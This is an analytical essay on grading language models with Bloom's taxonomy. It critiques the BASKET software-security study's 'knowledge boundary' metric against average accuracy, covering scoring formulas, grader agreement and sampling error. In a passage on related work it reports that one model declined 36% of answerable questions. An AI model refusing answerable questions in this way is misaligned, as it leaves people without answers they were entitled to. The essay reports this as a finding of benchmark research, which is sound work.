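# Bloom's taxonomy as a graded test of AI models: the highest reliable level compared with average accuracy

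## Bloom's taxonomy and three ways to score a model

Bloom's taxonomy classifies what teachers want their students to be able to do with what they learn. A committee of American college examiners, chaired by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, published it in 1956. A 2001 revision gave it the six levels in use today: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. Teachers mostly use it to plan courses and write exams. Lately a few researchers have used it to grade large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 1,172 software security questions and tasks, spread over all six levels, to find how far up them each model stayed reliable.

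Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash was one of the five models. Siddiq and colleagues ran it at two temperatures (temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is). The table shows its results at the lower temperature, as shares of the available marks. Where a level draws on two sources of questions, the figure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is the average Siddiq and colleagues use.

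| Bloom level | What the model had to do | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Answer multiple-choice questions | 85.4% |
| Understand | Name the flaw in a piece of code; answer course quiz questions | 87.5% |
| Apply | Explain how an attacker would exploit the flaw | 87.2% |
| Analyze | Repair the code and justify the repair | 82.6% |
| Evaluate | Write a threat report on a small web application | 68.6% |
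| Create | Complete project assignments from a graduate course | 88.5% |

Gemini earned about 84% of the marks over all 1,172 items (an item is a single test question or task). This average is its aggregate accuracy, the shortest way to report the results. The column of six scores is its level profile. Siddiq and colleagues add a single level, which they call the knowledge boundary. Roughly, they start at Remember, move up until the model first scores below a pass mark, and report the last level it passed. The pass mark is called the reliability threshold, written τ. With τ at 70%, Gemini's knowledge boundary is Analyze, because it scored 1.4 points below the threshold at Evaluate.

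Oddly, Gemini's best score is at Create, two levels above its boundary, and has no effect on that boundary. Lowering τ to 60% moves the boundary up to Create, even though the model's answers are the same. The average is 84% at either threshold, but it doesn't show that threat reports are this model's weak spot. The scores at the top two levels also come from small samples, with 26 case studies at Evaluate and 12 tasks at Create.

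Whether a reader learns more about the model from "Analyze" than from "84%" depends on what the levels are and whether success at one level requires success at the ones below. The people who devised the levels had a more modest aim than ranking anyone.

### Where the taxonomy came from

The idea for the taxonomy came out of an informal meeting of college examiners at the 1948 convention of the American Psychological Association in Boston. Bloom, then associate director of the Board of Examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted to reduce the work of preparing comprehensive examinations every year. If faculty at different universities could agree on what a question measured, they could share banks of questions. David Krathwohl belonged to the original group and later helped lead the revision. In *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), he recalls that Bloom enlisted measurement specialists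 from across the United States, many of whom had the same problem, and that they met about twice a year from 1949. Their handbook, published in 1956, drew little attention at first, partly because teachers did not know the word "taxonomy", but it was eventually translated into 22 languages.

Bloom hoped the taxonomy would not only classify exam questions but also provide a common language for talking about learning goals and a way to check whether a course's aims, activities and tests matched one another. In practice, people often used it to review a curriculum or an exam by classifying every objective or question and counting how many fell into each category. These reviews evaluated the curriculum or exam rather than the students, and according to Krathwohl, they almost always showed a heavy emphasis on recall.

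The 1956 categories were Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation, ordered from simple to complex and from concrete to abstract. Bloom and his colleagues also assumed that the categories formed a cumulative hierarchy, in which a learner must master each category before the next.

Lorin Anderson and Krathwohl assembled the group that revised the scheme. It worked from 1995 to 2000, according to Quincy College, and included specialists in cognitive psychology, curriculum and testing. Teachers often talk about "understanding", but the original had no category by that name, so the group renamed Comprehension to Understand. It changed the other nouns to verbs too. Synthesis became Create and swapped places with Evaluation, which made Create the top level. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*, a study of biology exams, attributes the swap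 to evidence that the two categories were in the wrong order of complexity, and adds that researchers and instructors had found the old categories hard to tell apart.

### The six levels of the 2001 revision

Krathwohl illustrates the revised levels with teacher Gwendolyn Airasian's classroom unit on the taxes that the British Parliament imposed on its American colonies before the Revolution. Her four objectives cover four of the levels, and tasks for the other two are easy to think of.

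Remember means retrieving something from long-term memory. Airasian wants her students to remember specific parts of the Sugar, Stamp and Townshend Acts. Understand means working out the meaning of something read, heard or seen, which includes summarizing, comparing and explaining. Her students must explain what the Acts meant for different groups of colonists. Apply means carrying out a procedure in a given situation. Airasian set no objective of this kind, but using a schedule of duties to calculate what a Boston merchant owed on a cargo would fit.

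To Analyze is to break material into parts and see how they relate to one another and to the whole. A student might separate the legal argument in a pamphlet against the Stamp Act from its complaints about cost. To Evaluate is to judge by criteria or standards, as Airasian's students do when they edit their own and each other's writing. To Create, in the revision's sense, is to put elements together into a new and coherent whole. The students do this when they write the pieces they edit. Each picks a colonial character or group and writes a persuasive editorial from that position, with at least one supporting reason that the class has not covered.

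In this unit, the students create first and evaluate afterwards. The levels are ordered by complexity, and a teacher does not have to follow that order from week to week.

The six levels also overlap in difficulty. The revision divides them into 19 specific processes, and Krathwohl calls explaining, which belongs to Understand, more complex than executing a procedure, which belongs to Apply, one level up. The revisers accepted this overlap to follow teachers' own usage. Krathwohl claims only that if one could place the "center point" of each level on a scale of judged complexity, the six points would probably run from simple to complex.

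### Four types of knowledge

An objective has a verb and a noun. In "remember the law of supply and demand", the verb names a mental process and the noun names what the student is to remember. The 1956 scheme combined both in its Knowledge category, which made that category unlike the other five. The revision separated them, making the six levels one dimension and four types of knowledge a second.

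Factual knowledge consists of a subject's terms and basic details, such as the provisions of the Stamp Act. Conceptual knowledge is knowledge of how those details fit together in classifications, principles and theories. Airasian's objective about the consequences of the Acts is an example. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something and when to use a given method. Metacognitive knowledge is knowledge about thinking, including one's own, such as a student's knowledge of which mistakes she tends to make in her essays.

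The four types of knowledge and six levels make a grid of 24 cells, which the revisers named the Taxonomy Table. Airasian's first objective goes in the cell for remembering facts. The editorial goes in two cells, because students draw on both facts and concepts to write it. Her rows for procedural and metacognitive knowledge stay empty. Krathwohl suggests she might fill them by teaching a procedure for editing or getting students to notice their own habitual errors.

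The four types of knowledge do not fall in a strict order from concrete to abstract. Iowa State University's *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*, a guide for teachers, warns that some conceptual knowledge may be more abstract than some procedural knowledge. The grid's two dimensions are also related. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* classified 940 questions, most of them from biology courses at one American university, and found that the type of knowledge and the mental process tended to go together.

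Biology education researchers mostly ignore the second dimension and sort questions by process alone, as do Siddiq and colleagues. Each of their six scores already averages over different kinds of knowledge, so a model that does well on terminology but poorly on procedures could get the same score at a level as one that does the reverse.

### Sorting tasks and ranking test-takers

Krathwohl defines the taxonomy as a framework for classifying statements of what teachers expect or intend students to learn. These statements are objectives, and by extension the taxonomy also classifies the tasks that test them. A task's level depends on its setting. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* gives the example of an exam question about a graph, which calls for Remember rather than Analyze if the instructor has already handed out a study guide with the accepted analyses.

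Saying that a student who sits the exam "is at Analyze" requires a further assumption, that people succeed and fail in the order of the levels. Someone who can do Analyze tasks should also manage every level below, and someone who fails at Evaluate should also fail at Create. A single level describes a person rather well if this assumption holds, but otherwise it leaves out whatever the person can do above the first level they fail. Gemini's results are an example of an inversion, where a test-taker does better at a higher level than at a lower one.

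The cumulative hierarchy in the 1956 handbook gave some basis for the assumption. The revision made the hierarchy less strict, and studies have found mixed support at best for the idea that people learn this way. Siddiq and colleagues take their levels from the revision, but a rule that stops at the first failure fits the stricter hierarchy of 1956.

The rule can be partly defended without a theory of learning. Siddiq and colleagues describe τ as the minimum acceptable performance for security-critical work, and a company that relies on a model for such work may want no weak level below the one it relies on. This seems reasonable, but it does not explain why a poor score at Evaluate disqualifies a model at Create and not the reverse. Only a claim about the order of the levels can justify that asymmetry.

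Aggregate accuracy also depends on an assumption. It treats marks as interchangeable, so a mark lost on a threat report counts no more than one lost on a quiz. The level profile assumes less than either single figure, because it requires only that the items be sorted correctly by level.

### Other meanings of "knowledge boundary"

Siddiq and colleagues took the term "knowledge boundary" from earlier research on language models, but they use it differently. In most of that research, the boundary is between facts or questions, not between levels.

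Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, note that a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. They therefore count a fact as inside the model's knowledge boundary if at least one wording *q* gives the right answer *a* a probability P(*a* | *q*) > ε, where the cutoff ε is above one half, and as outside it otherwise. They divide the facts inside the boundary into those the model produces under any wording and those it produces only under some.

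Yin and colleagues wrote an algorithm to find the limit of a model's knowledge. It adjusts the wording of a question step by step to make the right answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. On one set of facts, Meta's LLaMA2 answered 24% correctly when asked in one randomly chosen wording, 50% when a correct answer to any of several paraphrases counted, and 70% with the optimized wordings. To check whether the algorithm was adding the answers to the questions, they also ran it on false facts. The model gave the false answer only 3.4% of the time, up from 1.3%.

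A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), arranges such definitions one inside another. The innermost boundary contains what a model gets right under every wording a tester tries. The second contains what the model can produce under at least one wording, and is the boundary Yin and colleagues use. The third contains everything humans know.

Other researchers study when a model should decline to answer. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes 960 answerable questions with 240 that have no supportable answer, some of them about invented people and events. A good model answers the first kind and says "I don't know" to the second. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones. Its result on the unanswerable questions calls for some caution, because a simple classifier could largely tell the two kinds of question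 apart by their wording.

*Know2Guess* draws the line based on the questions themselves, while other papers draw it based on the model. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a family of training methods in which developers treat the questions a model gets right as its knowledge boundary and train it to refuse the rest. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a question falls inside the boundary if the model answers it with high confidence and outside if the model is very uncertain. A question that the model answers confidently but wrongly would fall outside a boundary based on correctness and inside one based on confidence.

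Siddiq and colleagues object that dividing questions into answerable and unanswerable is too coarse for a model used as a tutor, because a plausible, partly correct answer can still teach a security concept wrongly. Their own boundary is a Bloom level, which can change even when the model's stored knowledge stays the same. For example, with τ at 70%, Gemini-2.5-Flash's boundary is Analyze at the lower temperature and Create at the higher one.

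## How the knowledge boundary is calculated

Siddiq and colleagues named their test BASKET. They limited its scope to software security, one of the 21 areas in the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, a reference work for the field. Most of the material already existed as quizzes, coursework and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so they mainly chose items and assigned them to levels.

### The items and the grading

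About 97% of the items belong to the four lower levels.

| Bloom level | Items | Source | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 266 | 142 questions from online courses, 124 from quiz websites | Right or wrong |
| Understand | 239 | 39 course quiz questions; 100 code samples with two prompts each | 1 to 5 per answer |
| Apply | 315 | 15 course quiz questions; the same 100 samples with three prompts each | 1 to 5 per answer |
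| Analyze | 314 | 14 course quiz questions; the same 100 samples with three prompts each | 1 to 5 per answer |
| Evaluate | 26 | Small web applications with known flaws | Up to 100 per report |
| Create | 12 | Parts of five graduate course projects | Up to 10 per project |

The multiple-choice questions for the Remember level came from three online courses, by Codio, Google and IBM, and from five websites. Only 124 of the websites' 1,413 cybersecurity questions dealt with software security. Siddiq and colleagues paraphrased all 266 questions because the models might have seen the originals in training. Some course questions have several right options, and a model got credit only if it chose all of them and no others.

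The code samples at the next three levels come from *SALLM* (2023), a benchmark that two of the same researchers helped create to test whether models write secure Python code. It pairs each programming request with an insecure solution. BASKET reuses these solutions, which cover 45 types of flaw, as code for the models to examine.

One prompt states that the code contains a vulnerability, another asks whether it does, and a third, used only at Apply and Analyze, names the flaw. Each code sample therefore produces eight items across three levels, and 800 of BASKET's 1,172 items depend on the same 100 short programs. A program that is hard for a model can lower its scores at all three levels, so those scores are less independent than the item counts suggest.

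Human graders scored these answers from 1 to 5 using a written description of each score. When the task was to name the flaw, a 3 meant that the model named the right flaw but gave the wrong number for it in the standard public catalog, or no number. When the task was to repair the code, a 3 meant that the repair worked but the explanation was superficial. A model that repaired every program correctly but gave only superficial explanations would therefore fail Analyze with τ at 70%.

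The overview of BASKET's levels lists repairing code under Apply, but in the experiment, Siddiq and colleagues asked for repairs at the Analyze level and used Apply for explaining attacks.

The case studies for Evaluate come from XBOW, a startup that uses language models to look for weaknesses in software. Waisman (2024) announced in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the company was making 104 test applications public. The applications have three grades of difficulty, and Siddiq and colleagues used an algorithm to pick a small set from each grade that covered every type of flaw. For each application, the model had to write a report describing the application's parts, listing at least five threats and rating them. Two graders marked the reports in seven categories. Identifying and documenting the threats was worth 30 of the 100 points, and rating them was worth 10.

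For the Create level, the models completed projects from a secure software engineering course that the study's senior author teaches. The first author, who had taken the course, graded the work, and the senior author settled any discrepancies. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that these projects reflect one instructor's approach and may not represent security engineering more broadly.

### Models and settings

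Besides Gemini-2.5-Flash, Siddiq and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-5-Mini and two small models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each model at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, except GPT-5-Mini, whose temperature OpenAI fixes at 1.0. This gave nine combinations of model and temperature.

GPT-5-Mini also had an advantage at the levels above Remember, because Siddiq and colleagues limited the other models' answers to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) but could not do so for GPT-5-Mini. The missing limit probably made no difference to short answers, but it may have mattered for threat reports, where GPT-5-Mini had the best result, 92.8 points out of 100.

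The BASKET results are useful for illustrating a method, but they do not show the state of AI, because all five models are far behind those of late 2026. Models released in September and October 2026 hold the top three places on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models by the work they deliver. Small models have improved too. In August 2026 the AI blogger Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a later relative of BASKET's Qwen model, had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a general index of ability.

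### What pass@1 measures

At the Remember level, the models answered each question eight times per setting, except GPT-5-Mini, which answered once. Siddiq and colleagues used these answers to calculate pass@1, the probability that a single answer is correct.

The measure comes from research on programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. For each problem they had the model write n programs and counted the number c that passed the problem's tests. From these counts they estimated the chance that at least one of k programs would work:

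pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no working program, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one. When k is 1, the fraction is (n − c)/n, so pass@1 is c/n, the share of programs that work.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in two of eight tries. Its pass@1 is 25%, its pass@3 is 1 − 20/56, or 64%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 6/56, or 89%. The model is equally unreliable in all three cases, but a larger k gives it more chances to answer correctly.

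Allowing several attempts makes sense for a programmer, who can run several programs and keep the one that works. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems when it wrote one program for each and 70.2% when it wrote 100. Someone who asks a chatbot what an attack is called usually gets one answer and has no test to run on it. So pass@1 is the natural measure of reliability, though Siddiq and colleagues also report pass@3 and pass@5.

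Even pass@1 does not show whether a model is consistent. A model could score 75% by answering the same three quarters of the questions correctly every time, or by answering each question correctly three times out of four. At the five higher levels, the models gave only one answer to each item at each temperature, so their consistency there is unknown. In the definition of the boundary, "reliable" therefore means that the average mark at a level is high enough.

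### How far the graders agreed

People had to judge the answers at every level above Remember, and two people may give the same answer different marks. To measure this, two of the researchers graded 237 answers to course questions and 365 answers about code samples. They reported their agreement as Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and E is the share expected if each grader assigned marks at random but kept their usual mix of marks. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, if E were 30%, a kappa of 0.42 would mean the graders gave the same mark to 59% of the answers.

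The graders' kappa was 0.41 for the course questions and 0.42 for the code samples. Siddiq and colleagues call this moderate agreement, the conventional label for values from 0.41 to 0.60. In a 2012 article on kappa for medical researchers, McHugh considers this convention too lenient. She regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate and would put little confidence in results based on it.

This may be too harsh on BASKET. Kappa can be low even when graders nearly always agree, because chance agreement is high when most answers deserve similar marks. McHugh cites a laboratory study with a kappa of 0.555 and raw agreement of 94.2%, and recommends reporting both figures. BASKET's average marks for the middle levels all lie between 3.6 and 4.9, so its kappa may be low for the same reason. The original form of kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5.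 Without the raw agreement, it is hard to tell how much these small differences lowered BASKET's kappa.

After this trial, the senior author resolved the disagreements about how to grade, and the graders divided the remaining answers. Siddiq and colleagues do not report a second kappa to show whether agreement improved. Random differences between graders should mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers, but a consistently strict grader is a bigger concern. Half a point on a five-point scale is ten percentage points, as large as the gap between a 60% threshold and a 70% threshold.

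### From marks to a boundary

Once each level has a score, Siddiq and colleagues put all six on a common scale. They write R(m, l) for the raw score of model m at level l, and r_min and r_max for the lowest and highest scores the grading allows. The normalized score is

S(m, l) = (R(m, l) − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

The lowest possible score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, a raw score of 4 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75.

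The six levels are numbered l_1 for Remember through l_6 for Create. The knowledge boundary of model m is then

K_B(m) = max{l_k : S(m, l_j) ≥ τ for all j ≤ k}

The condition "for all j ≤ k" stops the count at the first failure. If the model fails at Remember, no level qualifies and the boundary is "None".

Here is an invented model, with its normalized scores in the third column. The last column shows the raw scores divided by five instead.

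| Bloom level | Raw score (1 to 5) | By the formula | Divided by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Understand | 4.4 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Apply | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Analyze | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Evaluate | 3.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Create | 4.4 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With τ at 0.7, a model with the formula's scores passes Remember, Understand, Apply and Analyze, then fails Evaluate with 0.65. Its boundary is Analyze, and its 0.85 at Create doesn't change that. With τ at 0.8, the model first fails at Apply, so its boundary drops to Understand even though it scores 0.80 at Analyze. With τ at 0.6, it passes every level, so its boundary is Create.

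Dividing by five gives higher scores. With τ at 0.7, the same model then passes all six levels, so its boundary moves from Analyze to Create.

Siddiq and colleagues are inconsistent about how they convert raw scores. They equate thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with raw scores of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, which is correct if one divides by five. Their formula would turn those raw scores into 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. The boundaries they publish also fit division by five. For example, they report that Gemini at the lower temperature passes Analyze with τ at 0.8. Only division by five puts it above that threshold, at 82.6%, while the formula gives 78.3%.

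### The published boundaries

Siddiq and colleagues calculated a boundary for each of the nine settings at three thresholds.

| Temperature | Model | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | GPT-4o-Mini | Create | Create | Evaluate |
| 0.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Create | Analyze | Analyze |
| 0.2 | Qwen-2.5 | Evaluate | Analyze | Analyze |
| 0.2 | Llama-3.1 | Analyze | Analyze | None |
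| 0.8 | GPT-4o-Mini | Create | Create | None |
| 0.8 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Create | Create | Evaluate |
| 0.8 | Qwen-2.5 | Create | Analyze | Analyze |
| 0.8 | Llama-3.1 | Analyze | Analyze | None |
| 1.0 | GPT-5-Mini | Create | Create | Create |

Raising the threshold τ can never raise the boundary, whatever the scores are, because a stricter threshold can only remove levels from the set that qualifies. The boundary would contract even for a model that was equally good at every level, once τ passed its score. The contraction alone therefore does not show that models find it harder to sustain performance at higher levels under stricter requirements, which is how the paper interprets it. How far each boundary falls, and at which level the model first fails, do depend on the results.

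Siddiq and colleagues also conclude that a model's boundary depends on the performance a user requires. In the table, six of the nine settings reach Create at a threshold of 0.6, four at 0.7 and only one at 0.8. Their broader conclusion, that most models are confined to lower levels, is therefore true only at some thresholds.

Only GPT-5-Mini has a boundary of Create throughout. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that advanced reasoning helps extend the boundary. That is plausible, but one model is not much evidence, especially since it could write longer answers than the others.

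The effect of temperature is harder to interpret. With τ at 0.8, GPT-4o-Mini's knowledge boundary drops from Evaluate at the lower temperature to None at the higher one, which Siddiq and colleagues present as an example of randomness undermining reliability. But its combined pass@1 at Remember fell only from 80.2% to 78.4%, just enough to fail the first level and lose credit for all the others. With pass@3, it would have passed Remember at both temperatures.

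Gemini's boundary moves the other way, from Analyze to Evaluate, when the temperature rises. Siddiq and colleagues suspect that temperature and depth of reasoning interact in a complex way. Gemini's score for threat reports rose from 68.6 to 87.4 points, but there was only one report per application at each temperature. Repeating the test would help show whether the rise is stable.

### Reasons for preferring a boundary to an average

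Siddiq and colleagues look beyond aggregate accuracy because they think it can hide shallow competence. Many security benchmarks consist largely of factual questions, and others test a single job such as writing secure code. A model might score well on such a benchmark through good recall without being able to assess a whole system. They found this unevenness in their own results and argue that evaluations should explicitly test how deeply a model reasons. They think this would be useful in teaching, where students could rely on a model for definitions but would need a warning before relying on it for threat reports.

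These are good reasons to report the levels separately, but a level profile already does that. They do not settle whether to reduce the profile to a boundary.

The case for the boundary comes from earlier research on what models know. Siddiq and colleagues describe a knowledge boundary as a threshold beyond which a model stops giving reliable answers and starts to guess or hallucinate (state invented things as fact). Such a change would be worth locating, but the calculation only compares an average mark with τ. A model whose mark falls from 71% to 69% can cross the boundary without any change in the kind of mistakes it makes. Siddiq and colleagues study the mistakes separately, in a list of 51 misconceptions, but they do not use the list to calculate the boundary.

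Critics of the taxonomy have argued that its hierarchy is too rigid, that it lacks support from cognitive psychology and that its categories oversimplify complex reasoning. Siddiq and colleagues reply that they use it as a "task-design scaffold", a practical way to produce assessments of increasing complexity, and not as a model of how people or language models think.

This reply works for the choice of tasks and the six separate scores, but less well for the boundary, which still depends on the order of the levels.

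## The boundary and the average computed from the same scores

The same six level scores give both a knowledge boundary and an average, so we can check how often the two disagree. Siddiq and colleagues show the combined scores only in a chart, but they print the separate results behind them. The profiles below are reconstructed from those results.

### Rebuilding the level profiles

The score for Remember is the harmonic mean of pass@1 on the website questions and pass@1 on the course questions. For two scores a and b, the harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b), which is a little closer to the lower score than the ordinary average is. GPT-4o-Mini at the lower temperature got 0.73 on the website questions and 0.89 on the course questions, so its Remember score is 2 × 0.73 × 0.89 / 1.62, or 80.2%.

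The score for each of Understand, Apply and Analyze is the harmonic mean of the course quiz mark and the average mark on the two or three prompts about the code samples, divided by five. Averaging the prompt marks is a guess, because Siddiq and colleagues do not explain how they combined them. The score for Evaluate is the average report total out of 100, and the score for Create is the average of the five project totals out of 10.

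| Model (temperature) | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create | Six-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini (1.0) | 86.0 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 92.8 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.8) | 86.4 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 71.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-Mini (0.8) | 78.4 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.2) | 85.4 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 82.6 | 68.6 | 88.5 | 83.3 |
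| GPT-4o-Mini (0.2) | 80.2 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 83.4 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.8) | 80.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 61.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.2) | 80.0 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1 (0.8) | 72.9 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 46.9 | 61.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1 (0.2) | 75.5 | 85.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 70.3 |

The six-level average weights all levels equally, whereas aggregate accuracy weights all items equally, so in BASKET aggregate accuracy depends almost entirely on the four lower levels. A model with full marks on those levels and zero for every threat report and project would have an aggregate accuracy of 97% and a six-level average of 67%.

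These profiles reproduce all 27 published boundaries, but two of them match only after rounding. Qwen's score for Remember is 0.799875 at both temperatures, which reaches a threshold of 0.8 only when rounded to two decimals. Without rounding, its boundary at that threshold would be None instead of Analyze. The pass@1 figures used to compute this score are already rounded, so the published tables don't show whether Qwen's exact score reaches 0.8.

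The marks for Gemini's fourth project at the higher temperature also contain an error. The two parts earned 0 and 6, but the printed total is 1. If the total should be 6, Gemini's score for Create rises to 81.5% and its boundary with τ at 0.8 becomes Create instead of Evaluate. But the 6 may be the misprint, since other models earned the maximum of 10 on this project with 5 for each part.

### What the printed formula would change

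The match depends on dividing each score by its maximum instead of using the printed formula. If x is a model's share of the marks, so that its raw score is 5x, the formula requires

(5x − 1)/4 ≥ τ, or x ≥ (4τ + 1)/5

Thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 therefore correspond to 68%, 76% and 84% of the marks instead of 60%, 70% and 80%. Under these stricter requirements, nine of the 27 boundaries fall.

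| Model (temperature) | τ | Published boundary | Boundary by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.2) | 0.6 | Evaluate | Analyze |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.8) | 0.6 | Create | Evaluate |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.8) | 0.7 | Create | Evaluate |
| Llama-3.1 (0.2 and 0.8) | 0.7 | Analyze | None |
| GPT-4o-Mini (0.2) | 0.8 | Evaluate | None |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.2) | 0.8 | Analyze | Apply |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.2 and 0.8) | 0.8 | Analyze | None |

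One could also read the formula as subtracting 1 only at the three middle levels, where the graders used the five-point scale. Then only four boundaries fall, all at τ = 0.8. GPT-5-Mini's boundary stays at Create under every reading.

Subtracting the minimum seems more sensible, because an answer that scores 1 is wrong or irrelevant, and dividing by five still gives it 20%. But either convention would work if the thresholds matched it.

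### Where the two rankings disagree

The boundary and the average conflict most sharply for GPT-4o-Mini. With τ at 0.8, it passes five of the six levels at each temperature and misses the other by two points or less. It misses Create at the lower temperature and Remember at the higher one, so its boundary drops from Evaluate to None. Meanwhile, its six-level average rises from 83.0% to 83.9%, and its aggregate accuracy from 81.8% to 82.0%.

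Small changes in the model's answers produced this. Its score on the course questions stayed at 0.89, and its score on the website questions fell from 0.73 to 0.70, a drop of about four questions out of 124. The improvement at Create came mostly from one part of one project, where the model's mark rose from 2 to 7.

Even the choice of average matters here. If all 266 Remember questions counted equally, GPT-4o-Mini would score about 80.1% at the higher temperature, as the course questions slightly outnumber the website questions. It would then pass all six levels, and its boundary would be Create instead of None. (Rounding in the published scores leaves room for anything from 79.6% to 80.6%.)

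At the higher temperature, Qwen's six-level average is almost eight points below GPT-4o-Mini's, but Qwen's boundary is Analyze when τ is 0.8. Qwen leads by 1.6 points at Remember and by less than a point at Analyze, while GPT-4o-Mini leads at the other four levels, including by 12.8 points at Evaluate and 24.5 at Create. Someone choosing a model for security work would need a very specific reason to prefer Qwen.

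Such reversals are uncommon among the 36 pairs that the nine settings form. The boundary and the six-level average rank no pairs in opposite orders with τ at 0.6, one pair at 0.7, and five at 0.8. Four of those five involve GPT-4o-Mini at the higher temperature. There are no reversals at 0.6 partly because six settings tie at a boundary of Create, even though their averages range from 76% to 89%.

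The boundary also doesn't show inversions. At the lower temperature, Gemini does far better at Create than at Evaluate, but at the higher temperature it scores 87.4% at Evaluate and 71.5% at Create. GPT-5-Mini's boundary of Create doesn't show that Remember is its lowest-scoring level and Evaluate its highest.

Some inversions are partly due to the scoring. A wrong multiple-choice answer earns nothing, while the worst answer about a code sample earns one fifth of the marks. Dividing the raw scores by five puts Understand above Remember in eight of the nine settings, but subtracting the minimum first reduces that to five. It also lowers GPT-5-Mini's score for Analyze to 85.8%, just below its score for Remember. Gemini's 20-point gap between Evaluate and Create at the lower temperature does not depend on this adjustment.

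### Sampling error near the threshold

The items in a test are only some of the questions that its designers could have asked. A different selection would have given a slightly different score, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the likely size of that difference, the standard error, beside every score. For N independent questions with right-or-wrong answers and a score θ between 0 and 1, the standard error is

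SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/N)

Suppose a model's true score is 85% at every level, and a tester gives it 80 questions per level with τ set at 0.8. Its correct boundary is Create, the highest level. The standard error at each level is 4.0 percentage points, so the threshold is only 1.25 standard errors below the true score. If the errors follow a normal curve, the model passes any one level 89.4% of the time and all six about 51% of the time (0.894⁶).

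That estimate is somewhat too low because the normal curve leaves out part of the probability that the model gets exactly 64 of 80 answers right, the minimum needed to pass a level. The exact binomial probability of passing a level is 91.6%, which makes the chance of passing all six levels 59%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. With very few questions, the intervals can extend above 100%, or have zero width when a model answers every question correctly. For right-or-wrong questions, they recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method instead.

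Even by the exact calculation, the reported boundary is too low in 41% of tests. The most common wrong result is None, which occurs in 8% of tests, because a model that fails Remember gets None whatever it scores on the other levels. In 23% of tests the reported boundary is Understand or lower. Two tests of this model with different questions would give the same boundary only 38% of the time. The average over all 480 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it would usually fall between 82% and 88%. To give the model a 95% chance of passing all six levels, the tester would need about 300 questions per level.

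Schools have used much shorter tests to assign levels. UCSMP's *Van Hiele Levels and Achievement in Secondary School Geometry* describes a project that tested a theory of how people come to understand geometry on about 2,500 American students. The test had 25 multiple-choice questions, five for each level. If passing a level took four correct answers out of five, a student with a true score of 85% at every level would pass all five only 41% of the time.

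BASKET has more items per level than that, but several of its scores are very close to a threshold. GPT-4o-Mini's score for Remember has a standard error of up to 2.6 points. At both temperatures, the score is closer than that to the 0.8 threshold, so a different set of questions could easily have reversed the two results.

Related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with school mathematics problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across selections was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between answers to questions from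 the same source.

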